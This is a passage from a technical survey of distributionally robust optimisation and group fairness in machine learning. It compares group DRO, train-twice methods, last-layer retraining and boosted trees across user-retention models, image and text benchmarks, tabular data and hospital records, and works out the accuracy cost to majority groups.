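More generally, starting from an ERM fixed point, a small step towards robustness raises the total number of users only if an extra unit of loss increases the minority's departure rate by a larger proportion than the majority's. Neither of the retention functions above, 1 − R and e^(−R), meets this condition when the minority has the higher loss. In Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, robust training therefore protects the minority but does not increase the total. It could still bring a benefit through data, because minority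 users who stay supply examples that may improve the model for them without making it worse for anyone else. The survey could not show this benefit because every system was trained on the same number of tweets.

Evidence from real services is indirect. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) compared the use of AI tools across 147 countries and economies. In places where the main languages have little online text, use per head was less than half that elsewhere. The share of people using AI was still about 20 per cent lower after adjustment for income, electricity, internet access and age. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) describes the models' weaker performance in these languages as a likely cause. The comparison is consistent with the idea that poor service keeps people away, but it does not measure how many users leave when error rises by a given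 amount.

People may also leave for reasons other than error. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) applies several fairness rules to the same kind of retention model and finds that a rule can make the groups' shares diverge further if it equalises something other than what drives people away. If users leave a speech recognition system because of its mistakes, equalising losses helps keep the shares steady. But loan applicants may leave because they were rejected, even if the prediction behind the decision was accurate.

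Equal departure rates can also mean that everyone is leaving. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, therefore aim to keep every group's participation high. Their method plans a whole sequence of models in advance, using an estimate of how users will react. In one of their simulated environments, a single mistake usually makes a user leave. At the start, 60 per cent of the majority and 40 per cent of the minority are active. At the end, the active shares were:

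| Data and method | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ERM | 100% | 32% |
| Synthetic, loss-based DRO | 99% | 28% |
| Synthetic, group DRO | 100% | 22% |
| Synthetic, planning ahead | 97% | 92% |
| COMPAS, ERM | 79% | 27% |
| COMPAS, loss-based DRO | 34% | 18% |
| COMPAS, planning ahead | 79% | 27% |

On the synthetic data, planning ahead left majority participation 3 points lower and minority participation 60 points higher than ERM did. Both forms of DRO, which optimise one round at a time, kept fewer minority users than ERM. This conflicts with Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, perhaps because new users arrive differently in the two setups. In their simulation, each group gains 1,000 users every round however badly the model serves it, but here a shrinking group also attracts fewer new users, so early losses are hard to reverse.

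On COMPAS, loss-based DRO lost more than half of the majority users whom ERM kept, and a third of the minority users. This is consistent with the earlier tests on that data set, where noisy outcomes led loss-based DRO to raise error. Planning ahead did no better than ERM on COMPAS, and on the Adult income data it raised minority participation only from 29 to 32 per cent.

### Whether retraining settles down

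Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the population that results from its own use, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A stable model can still be unfair. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model is repeatedly retrained with ERM on a population split 70–30 between two groups, and becomes stable only when the smaller group is gone.

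Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replaced ERM with loss-based DRO in this kind of retraining. People in their test changed their features in response to the model but did not leave. After 30 rounds with the mildest response, minority accuracy was 67.0 per cent with DRO and 54.0 with ERM, while majority accuracy was 68.7 per cent with DRO and 89.3 with ERM. The majority was about four times as large, so DRO made at least six more mistakes on the majority for each mistake it avoided on the minority. Group sizes were stable, so no later gain in users offset the extra mistakes.

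They also proved that repeated DRO converges, under assumptions that *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) calls unrealistic. Jin and colleagues give an apparent counterexample in which the correct output is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and a group grows as the model's output gets closer to its number. In their calculation, repeated DRO swings between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. But at each step they find the worst population for the old model and then fit the new model to it. The exact min-max solution is 0 in the first round, where the two groups' losses are equal, and it stays there. The example therefore shows a problem with reweighting once per retraining using the previous model's losses, not with DRO itself.

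Jin and colleagues' alternative also uses the previous losses, but it changes the groups' weights more gradually. They prove that it converges if the population reacts weakly enough to the model. In simulations with departing users, it narrowed the gap between the groups' losses.

Most recent robust methods for performative prediction are designed for purposes other than lowering a minority's loss. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, guard against a wrong assumption about how people will respond to a model. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) proves convergence for a method that guards against sampling error.

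### When users can go elsewhere

People who leave one service may join another. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies groups that move towards whichever service predicts best for them, while each service retrains on the users it has. The total loss across all users never rises, even though no service uses a robust method. Each group tends to end up with a single service, and a small group can do better than it would under one shared model. This doesn't require a higher loss for the majority, although in simulations some groups did worse when new services opened.

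The result depends on users switching services readily. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models users who choose a habitual service with some probability and the most accurate one otherwise. If that probability is at least one half, a service can become very accurate for its own users and arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, because it gets no data from the people it would need to learn from. Reweighting its data cannot help, just as it could not help with typewritten digits that were absent from training.

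Their remedy is to ask rival models for predictions about those people and train on the answers. In a simulated market of five services, using census data on employment in Alabama, this raised one service's accuracy across the whole population from about 60 to 78 per cent, within about a point of a model trained on everyone. But training on the rivals' answers reduces the influence of the service's own users on the model, and Narang and colleagues note that a service concerned mainly with its existing users may prefer to give those answers less weight.

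## Birds, faces and sentence pairs: neural networks with labelled groups

A large neural network can fit every training example. The loss on each group then falls almost to zero, so the average and worst-group training losses reach their minimum together and group DRO has no trade-off to make between groups. The gap between groups appears only on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that group DRO helps the worst group much more if something stops the network from fitting every training example, which restores the trade-off.

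### Three data sets with a misleading cue

In Waterbirds, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, which match the type of bird 95 per cent of the time. Of the 4,795 training images, about 3,500 show landbirds on land and 1,060 show waterbirds on water. Only about 180 show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land. A network that used only the background would get 95 per cent of these images right.

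In CelebA, the network decides whether a celebrity's hair is blond. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men, so the network can use signs of gender as a shortcut. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the network decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which makes these words a misleading cue. The smallest of MultiNLI's six groups, in which the second sentence follows from the first but includes one of these words, contains 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

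Each group combines a correct answer with a value of the cue, such as "waterbird, land background". The group labels are available only during training. Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet50, a standard image network, for the images and BERT, an early language model, for the sentences. Both were pretrained on other data.

### When every training example fits

With the usual settings and long training, ERM got at least 99.9 per cent of the training examples right in every group. The table gives accuracy on new examples in per cent, for these settings and for two ways of preventing a perfect fit:

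| Data set and training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, usual settings | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
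| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, usual settings | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Under the usual settings, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and hardly better on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement in worst-group accuracy, but their table shows a 17-point rise on Waterbirds.

A linear model shows why the weights can have no effect on the final model. Suppose it has more coefficients than training examples, starts with all of them at zero and learns by gradient descent on the squared error. Every update adds a multiple of each training input to the coefficients. Changing the weights changes those multiples, but only one combination of the inputs fits all the examples (provided no input is a combination of the others). Training therefore ends at the same model whichever positive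 weights the developer chooses. In 2022, Zhai and colleagues extended this kind of result to wide neural networks and to weights that change during training. They also found that regularisation makes no difference if it is too weak to affect training accuracy. These results apply to the end of training, so the weights can still affect a network that stops training earlier, which may explain the Waterbirds result.

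The strong penalty in the table is an ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the network's parameters to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised the multiple from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The stronger penalty did not help BERT, so for MultiNLI they relied on early stopping, after three passes through the data. With early stopping, the image networks trained for a single pass.

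Both changes reduced ERM's worst-group accuracy on the image data, to as little as 6.7 per cent on Waterbirds. A network that cannot fit every example has to get some wrong, and errors on 56 birds hardly affect the average. With the strong penalty, ERM classified only 36 per cent of its worst group correctly even in training, compared with 97.5 per cent for group DRO. The constrained network has the same problem as the straight line in the threshold simulation, which could not follow two rules at once.

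Under early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ERM's. That comparison makes the drop on Waterbirds look small because early stopping had already lowered ERM's average. Group DRO with early stopping had an average accuracy 4.1 points below that of fully trained ERM on Waterbirds, 3.0 points below on CelebA and 1.1 points below on MultiNLI.

### What the majority groups paid

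Sagawa and colleagues report only average and worst-group accuracy, but these two numbers limit the majority's accuracy to a narrow range. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports ERM's accuracy for every group. On Waterbirds, it was 99.3 per cent for landbirds on land, 96.3 for waterbirds on water, 73.3 for landbirds on water and 72.6 for waterbirds on land.

The best group DRO model for Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 93.5 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 91.4. The average weights the groups by their shares of the training data, because the test set has equal numbers of each type of bird on the two backgrounds. Birds on the unusual background make up 5 per cent of the training data, and their accuracy must lie between 91.4 and 100 per cent. The accuracy for the other 95 per cent must therefore lie between 93.2 and 93.6. The same calculation for all three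 data sets gives:

| Group | Share of training data | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, unusual background | 5% | 73.1% | at least 91.4% |
| Waterbirds, usual background | 95% | 98.6% | 93.2–93.6% |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.9% | 47.2% | at least 88.9% |
| CelebA, everyone else | 99.1% | 96.0% | 92.8–92.9% |
| MultiNLI, neutral pairs with negation | 1% | 67.9% | at least 77.7% |
| MultiNLI, all other pairs | 99% | 82.5% | 81.2–81.4% |

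The CelebA and MultiNLI rows assume that the test data have about the same mix of groups as the training data. The ERM and DRO figures also come from separate sets of runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

On Waterbirds, the error for birds on their usual background rose from 1.4 to about 6.6 per cent. In a population with the same mix of groups as the training data, group DRO would make four or five extra mistakes on these birds for each mistake it avoided on the other birds. On CelebA, it would make seven to nine extra mistakes for each one avoided on blond men.

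The effect of group DRO on accuracy varied among the groups other than the worst one. On CelebA, accuracy for blond women was 89.1 per cent under ERM and at least 88.9 under group DRO, while accuracy for people with other hair colours fell from about 97 per cent to between 92 and 94. On MultiNLI, accuracy on contradictions without negation words, a large group, rose from 77.0 per cent to at least 77.7.

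### The training algorithm

The obvious way to train for the worst group is to find it at each step and update the network on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this type unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight q for every group, with the weights adding up to one, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw a training example z from it.
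2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q · ℓ(θ; z)), where ℓ is the loss and η_q a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Move the network's parameters θ a step of size η_θ · q_g in the direction that lowers the loss on z.

In practice they draw a batch of examples at a time.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, η_q is 0.01, and the groups' losses stay at 2 and 0.1. Each visit multiplies the first group's weight by about 1.02 and the second's by 1.001. After 100 visits to each, the first group's weight is e^1.9, or about 6.7, times the second's, so the weights are 0.87 and 0.13. One unlucky example changes them by only a per cent or two. If all the losses fall to zero, the multipliers become 1 and the weights stop changing.

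If the loss is convex, the worst-group loss of the average of the models visited approaches the minimum at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Halving the remaining gap therefore takes about four times as many steps. The bound on this gap also grows slightly faster than the number of groups. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the evidence for them is experimental. The algorithm takes less than 5 per cent longer than ordinary training.

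### The adjustment for group size

Even with the strong penalty, the group DRO network for Waterbirds was 15.4 points less accurate on new examples of its smallest group than on the training examples. For the largest group the difference was 1.0 point. Equal training losses therefore still leave the small group worse off, so Sagawa and colleagues added an allowance for its size:

minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of (mean training loss in g + C/√n_g)

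Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. The added term doesn't depend on θ, so it affects training only by changing which group counts as the worst. At C = 2, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,500 landbirds on land. The landbirds therefore count as worse off than the waterbirds only if their training loss is at least 0.23 higher.

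The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7, so it accounts for much of the majority's drop in accuracy in the earlier table. On CelebA, where the losses on new examples differed less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points and average accuracy fell by 0.1.

Worst-group validation accuracy for Waterbirds was highest at C = 2, where the groups' accuracies were close to each other. At C = 4 the adjustment was too large. The method then prioritised landbirds on land over the 56 waterbirds on land only if the landbirds' training loss was at least 0.47 higher. A network has a loss of 0.47 when it gives the right answer a probability of 63 per cent. Small groups did better than large ones, and landbirds on land lost accuracy.

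### When a fixed reweighting is enough

Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, the uncertainty set contains at least one population for which the robust model also has the lowest average loss. In the threshold simulation, the minority's share of that population is 30 per cent instead of 5. A developer who knew the population could weight the groups to match it from the start, instead of adjusting the weights during training. The proof doesn't make these weights easier to find, because they depend on the robust solution.

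Sagawa and colleagues tested the usual approach of giving every group equal weight. They sampled from each group equally often and used the same search over penalties and stopping points as for the other methods. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 83.3 per cent on CelebA, compared with 91.4 and 88.9 per cent for group DRO. On MultiNLI it was 64.8 per cent, below both ERM (66.4) and group DRO (77.7). Some small groups are easy to classify and some large ones are hard, so a group's size doesn't reliably indicate how much weight it needs.

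Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist at all. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, give an example with one parameter w and two groups, whose losses are

tanh(1 + w) + εw² and tanh(1 − w) + εw²

with ε very small. The higher of the two is lowest at w = 0, where both are 0.76. An equal mixture of the groups is flat at that point, but it is flat at the top of a hill. A training method that lowers the mixture's loss moves away from zero in one direction or the other, so that one group's loss falls a long way while the other's rises towards 1. No other mixture has its minimum at zero either.

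They also prove that any solution of the robust problem is at least a flat point of some mixture, even for many infinite sets of populations. They expect large networks to avoid the hilltop case, because the loss surfaces that training passes through are mostly level, with a few directions that curve upward, but they say this needs more evidence.

They therefore regard robust training as equivalent, in practice, to training on a well-chosen mixture of the groups. The mixture depends on the allowance that the developer subtracts from each group's loss before comparing groups. Almost any compromise between the groups can result, because they prove that a model that is a local minimum for some mixture also solves a robust problem with suitable allowances. Sagawa and colleagues' C/√n_g is one such allowance, with the sign reversed. Minimax regret, described earlier, subtracts the lowest loss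 that a model could reach on the group alone.

Słowik and Bottou recommend finding the lowest achievable loss for each group before using DRO. If that loss is unacceptable for some group, that group needs better data or a better model, and robust training would only make the others worse. In their example with a linear classifier, DRO raised the minority's accuracy from 58 to 82 per cent and lowered the majority's from 97 to 83.

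### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* uses the mistakes of a first network in place of group labels on the training examples. The developer trains that network with ERM for a limited time, lists the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data in which each listed example appears many times. For Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues trained the first network for 60 passes over the data and used 100 copies of each listed example for the second.

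The list contained 87.5 per cent of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19 per cent of the list. By these figures, the list held about 5 per cent of the training images, and 100 copies of each made up about 85 per cent of the second network's training data. When Liu and colleagues swapped each listed image for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the method acts as a rough way to change the groups' proportions.

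Accuracy in per cent was as follows, with CVaR for comparison:

| Method | Waterbirds, average / worst | CelebA, average / worst | MultiNLI, average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3 / 72.6 | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.4 / 67.9 |
| CVaR | 96.0 / 75.9 | 82.5 / 64.4 | 82.0 / 68.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3 / 86.7 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 78.6 / 72.6 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 / 91.4 | 92.9 / 88.9 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Training twice saves the developer labelling work, but on all three data sets it had lower accuracy than group DRO, both for the worst group and on average. The majority lost the most accuracy relative to group DRO on CelebA, where training twice lowered accuracy for everyone other than blond men from 96 to about 88 per cent.

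Unlike training twice, CVaR selects its high-loss examples again at every step. On Waterbirds the selection kept switching between groups, and at times it included as few as 20 per cent of the waterbirds on land. To test whether this switching does harm, Liu and colleagues updated their own list during training. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6 per cent when they updated the list every 50 passes through the data, but 77.1 per cent when they updated it every 10.

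### Balancing the data and retraining the last layer

A developer who has group labels can also discard examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. That leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Discarding examples can change the result even when reweighting cannot, because the network no longer has to fit the discarded ones. Słowik and Bottou cite unpublished work by David Lopez-Paz, who found that simple rebalancing in large networks can help the worst group as much as regularised group DRO does. Sometimes balancing only the class labels is enough; Liu and colleagues note that on CivilComments it gave about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO.

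Kirichenko and colleagues introduced last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting, in a 2023 paper. The developer trains the whole network with ERM, freezes everything except the final layer, and refits that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The last layer is a linear model on the features that the rest of the network computes, so its usual loss is convex and the result about fixed weights applies to it.

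In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, in the version of their paper from February 2026, accuracy in per cent was:

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3 | 62.6 | 94.9 | 47.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 89.3 | 83.8 | 88.1 | 81.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | 97.0 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 80.7 |
| Group DRO | 92.7 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 89.3 |
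| Jo and colleagues' method | 92.6 | 90.8 | 92.7 | 90.4 |

On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by almost 28 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.3 points. The ERM network had evidently learned what the birds look like, but its last layer relied too much on the background. Most of the accuracy that the majority groups lost under group DRO on this data set was therefore avoidable. On CelebA, however, last-layer retraining gave lower worst-group and average accuracy than group DRO.

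### What the newer methods cost

Average accuracy still falls in most recent comparisons, but not all. Gourabathina and colleagues start from an ERM network and find the held-out examples where it assigns a low probability to the right answer. They identify a few directions in the network's features along which these examples vary most, then correct its outputs only along those directions.

On CelebA, without any group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6 to 82.8 per cent, and average accuracy was 95.2 per cent, compared with 95.0 for ERM. Accuracy for everyone other than blond men stayed at 95.3 per cent. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose by 3.3 points, also with no fall in the average. But worst-group accuracy on CelebA was still about 6 points below group DRO's 88.9 per cent, so a developer who wants to close that gap may still have to accept lower accuracy on the majority.

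The result was different on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. ERM had an average accuracy of 88.6 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 41.7 per cent. Gourabathina and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy to 75.3 per cent but lowered average accuracy to 79.6 per cent. Five other methods they trained without group labels also raised worst-group accuracy above 70 per cent, and each lowered average accuracy by at least as much as theirs did.

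Their averages for Waterbirds seem to show the reverse, rising from 84.1 per cent with ERM to 93.7 per cent with their method. They probably averaged over the test set as it stands, in which half the birds of each type are on the unusual background. Liu and colleagues' accuracies for each group would give ERM an average of about 86 per cent on such a test set. Robust training can therefore raise or lower average accuracy on Waterbirds, depending on how common the unusual backgrounds are in the population being averaged.

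Jo and colleagues tested whether the minority group's gains last when the group changes. Their method, described earlier, guards against such changes by training on shifted versions of each image's features. In one test, the blond men in the training photographs wore no glasses and those in the test photographs did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent on the ordinary data. Last-layer retraining reached 50.3 per cent. Jo and colleagues' method reached 72.1 per cent, with average accuracy about 1 point below group DRO's. The thousand or so training examples of blond men had improved accuracy much more for similar men than for blond men in general.

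Part of the remaining error on Waterbirds comes from wrong labels, because three landbird species are labelled "waterbird". After Jo and colleagues corrected these labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6 to 94.1 per cent and its average accuracy from 92.7 to 94.7 per cent.

### Group labels for validation

Methods that train without group labels usually still need them to choose settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings for their train-twice method by average accuracy on validation data, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 62.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 40.6 per cent on CelebA. Both lower figures are below those of ERM tuned for its worst group. Tuning for the average tended to select weaker penalties and longer training, which let the network fit all the training data again.

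Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the test with a substitute that needs no group labels: accuracy on the worse of the two answers, such as "blond" and "not blond". With this rule, training twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.2 per cent on Waterbirds and 48.3 on CelebA, while last-layer retraining reached 89.0 and 73.7. The worst-group accuracy of their own method fell only a little without group labels, from 90.7 to 90.1 per cent on Waterbirds and from 85.0 to 82.8 on CelebA. The substitute suits CelebA, where the worst group belongs to the rarer answer. It would be less useful for a minority spread evenly over the answers.

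Group labels can help even when they are few or imprecise. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to 119 images without lowering worst-group accuracy, but accuracy fell to 76.0 per cent when they halved the set again. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO on CelebA using 64 groups, defined with a lipstick label in place of gender and four irrelevant attributes. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent with the right labels and 37.8 per cent for ERM.

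Waterbirds has an unusually helpful validation set because Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird in it equally between the two backgrounds. They warn that tuning would be harder and noisier on a set as skewed as the training data. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested that situation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, with little data and the same misleading cue in the validation images. So few minority examples remained that the choice of settings became unreliable. They also tried to produce the group labels automatically by clustering maps of the parts of each image that a network had relied on, but this worked poorly when the cue was complex or the minority very small. The most consistent method in their tests added altered copies of training images to break the link between the cue and the answer.

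Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, fit the last layer on the training data and use the worst-group loss on a labelled validation set to learn the rest of the network and the degree of robustness. This avoids training a separate network for each candidate setting. In a second version, for data with few group labels, another model predicts the missing labels. They report better worst-group accuracy both with and without group labels in training, but even the second version needs group labels in its validation data.

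## Tabular data and patient records

Lenders, hospitals and public agencies keep most of their information about people in tables. On such data, ordinary models often match robust ones in worst-group accuracy. In some tests, group DRO made predictions worse for some groups and hardly improved them for any other.

### Boosted trees and robust networks

A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions about their covariates, such as whether their income is above some amount, and makes the same prediction for everyone with the same answers. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It minimises average loss without giving any group extra weight.

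Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared such models with robust and fairness-enhancing methods. They trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 model types on eight data sets, and split each data set into four groups by two yes-or-no attributes, such as race and sex. The table gives the best accuracy they observed, in per cent, overall and for the worst group. LightGBM is a widely used boosted-tree program, and both networks are small neural networks.

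| Data set and prediction | LightGBM, overall / worst | ERM network, overall / worst | Group DRO network, overall / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, income | 82.7 / 79.8 | 82.1 / 79.1 | 81.6 / 78.3 |
| Census survey, public health insurance | 79.1 / 74.5 | 78.2 / 73.8 | 77.0 / 71.8 |
| Adult, income | 87.4 / 83.7 | 85.7 / 81.4 | 85.0 / 80.7 |
| Health survey, diabetes | 90.1 / 87.0 | 89.7 / 85.4 | 89.7 / 85.5 |
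| Communities, high crime | 91.0 / 83.6 | 87.9 / 78.7 | 89.4 / 81.6 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 73.4 / 71.8 | 72.4 / 71.5 | 70.2 / 68.2 |
| German credit, credit risk | 90.0 / 84.2 | 82.0 / 75.0 | 82.0 / 78.9 |
| University records, grades | 75.1 / 73.9 | 74.3 / 72.1 | 72.9 / 70.2 |

LightGBM had the highest accuracy throughout. Group DRO was less accurate than the ERM network on both measures in five of the eight data sets, and it clearly raised worst-group accuracy only on the two smallest. Loss-based DRO did much worse on some data sets. On the income survey, the best worst-group accuracy with CVaR was 58.2 per cent, about 21 points below the ERM network.

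The two figures in each cell can come from different configurations, so the table does not show how much accuracy the majority lost in exchange for the worst group's accuracy. Taking the best result also favours methods with more configurations. The appendix of *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* lists 12,544 combinations of settings for LightGBM, 405 for the ERM network and 1,620 for group DRO. This bias matters most for the German credit data, where the test set has only 100 people. LightGBM's lead over group DRO there probably comes from two people in a group of 38. The evidence from large data sets is stronger. On three of the four largest, XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, was significantly more accurate than both group DRO and DRO with a divergence ball, overall and for the worst group.

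In the appendix, two methods had a higher worst-group accuracy than every tree model, each on one data set and by about one point. On Adult, the method was a fairness constraint applied to boosted trees. On COMPAS, it was a network with a penalty on the variance of its losses, which is close to robust training with a small radius. That network also beat the ERM network on both measures in all eight data sets, though it had 15 times as many settings to choose from. Robust training with a small radius may therefore help a neural network even when a larger radius does harm.

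Gardner and colleagues also found that overall and worst-group accuracy tended to rise together across configurations, with a median correlation of 0.87. A developer who picked the most accurate model usually got good worst-group accuracy too. Choosing the robust networks by CVaR gave significantly lower worst-group accuracy. Trees were also faster to tune. On the largest data set, the full search took one day on an ordinary processor for XGBoost and 58 days on a graphics processor for the divergence ball.

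### Why a flexible model leaves little to trade

Gardner and colleagues did not identify why trees do well for the worst group, but they think it likely follows from the trees' high accuracy overall. A small example shows how that could happen. Suppose an outcome occurs for 30 per cent of a majority and 60 per cent of a 5 per cent minority, and the loss is the logarithmic loss that most classifiers minimise. A model can give everyone the same probability, or it can ask one question that separates the groups:

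| Model | Probabilities given | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number, ERM | 0.315 | 0.611 | 0.844 |
| One number, group DRO | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| One question, ERM | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.611 | 0.673 |

The question lowers the minority's loss more than group DRO does, without raising the majority's loss. After that, robust training cannot lower the minority's loss further, because what remains reflects chance, but it can still harm the majority. The minority still has the higher loss, so the worst-group loss stays at 0.673 as long as the majority's loss does not exceed that figure. Group DRO's objective therefore does not prevent the majority's loss from rising from 0.611 to 0.673.

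A tree can learn splits that separate the groups if the covariates distinguish them and the data include enough minority members. The models in this comparison had the sensitive attributes among their inputs. Without those attributes or any other covariate that distinguishes the groups, a tree has to trade one group's error against the other's, just as a linear model does.

### Predicting death in hospital

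Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues studied the same question using patient records in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2022). They predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days for 212,140 patients from Stanford's hospitals. They also predicted death among 21,139 intensive-care patients in the MIMIC-III database and 30,680 in the eICU database. They divided patients by race and ethnicity, by sex, and into six age bands.

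Their baseline was a neural network trained with ERM on all patients. They compared it with training a separate model for each group, training on equal numbers from each group, choosing the model that did best for its worst group, and five versions of group DRO. They measured the AUC (the probability that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived), the loss, and the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual risk).

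For deaths at Stanford, ERM gave these results by age:

| Age | Patients | Died in hospital | Deaths in the test data (about) | AUC (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 24,638 | 0.7% | 40 | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) |
| 30–45 | 47,177 | 0.6% | 70 | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) |
| 45–55 | 28,847 | 1.8% | 130 | 0.82 (0.78–0.85) |
| 55–65 | 37,717 | 2.5% | 240 | 0.82 (0.80–0.84) |
| 65–75 | 38,555 | 2.9% | 280 | 0.79 (0.76–0.81) |
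| 75–90 | 35,206 | 4.1% | 360 | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) |

Pfohl and colleagues found that group DRO did not improve AUC or loss for any of the 13 groups. When they grouped patients by age, it reduced the calibration error for those aged 75 to 90 by 0.0037, from 0.0068, which was its only improvement on these data. It otherwise raised the loss and calibration error and lowered the AUC, particularly for younger patients. With groups based on sex or race, the results were close to ERM's.

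This is probably because death is more common among older patients. A model that predicted only each age band's death rate would have a loss of 0.17 for patients aged 75 to 90 and 0.04 for those aged 30 to 45. Group DRO compares raw losses, so it concentrates on the oldest patients, although much of their loss may be unavoidable. Pfohl and colleagues also tried a version that first subtracts this baseline from each group's loss. It did the least harm to younger patients, while a version that used the AUC to find the worst-off group did the most.

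The results for the other outcomes were similar. For long stays, some versions of group DRO improved overall calibration but not the loss. No method beat ERM for readmission. In both intensive-care databases, ERM was, with few exceptions, the best method overall, for the worst group and for each group separately. The simpler alternatives typically did better than group DRO but rarely better than ERM. Among the exceptions, equal sampling lowered the calibration error for Black patients by 0.0035, and separate models lowered it by about 0.003 for the two youngest age bands. A few such exceptions could be luck, because each method has 39 comparisons with ERM (13 groups on three measures), and about two of the 95 per cent intervals would exclude zero even if the methods were equally good.

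The comparison was not quite even, because Pfohl and colleagues chose the network's size, learning rate and dropout (a form of regularisation) for ERM, then kept them for group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues' image tests suggest that group DRO may need stronger regularisation than ERM. But Gardner and colleagues tuned the network separately for group DRO, and group DRO was still less accurate than ERM on most of their data. Pfohl and colleagues say that robust training might do better with simpler models, smaller data sets or much rarer groups.

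Which group is worst off also depends on the measure. Patients aged 75 to 90 had the highest loss, but the youngest and oldest age groups tied for the lowest AUC. Among racial and ethnic groups, white patients, who made up more than half the total, had the lowest AUC, while Black patients had the highest calibration error.

### Cut-offs and small groups

Pfohl and colleagues set age boundaries at 30, 45, 55, 65 and 75. For the crime data, Gardner and colleagues divided communities at the median income and at 0.85 on a variable for the white share of the population. A different boundary would give a different worst group. As the threshold simulation showed, a cut-off that is too low can hide people with a high loss by grouping them with others whom the model fits well.

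Hu and Chen (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis*, say that one reason to train without group labels is that age bins are hard to choose. They apply Hashimoto and colleagues' divergence ball to models of survival time, so the developer specifies only α, the share of the smallest group to protect. Their method often scored better on fairness measures than methods that used the sensitive attributes, with some loss of accuracy.

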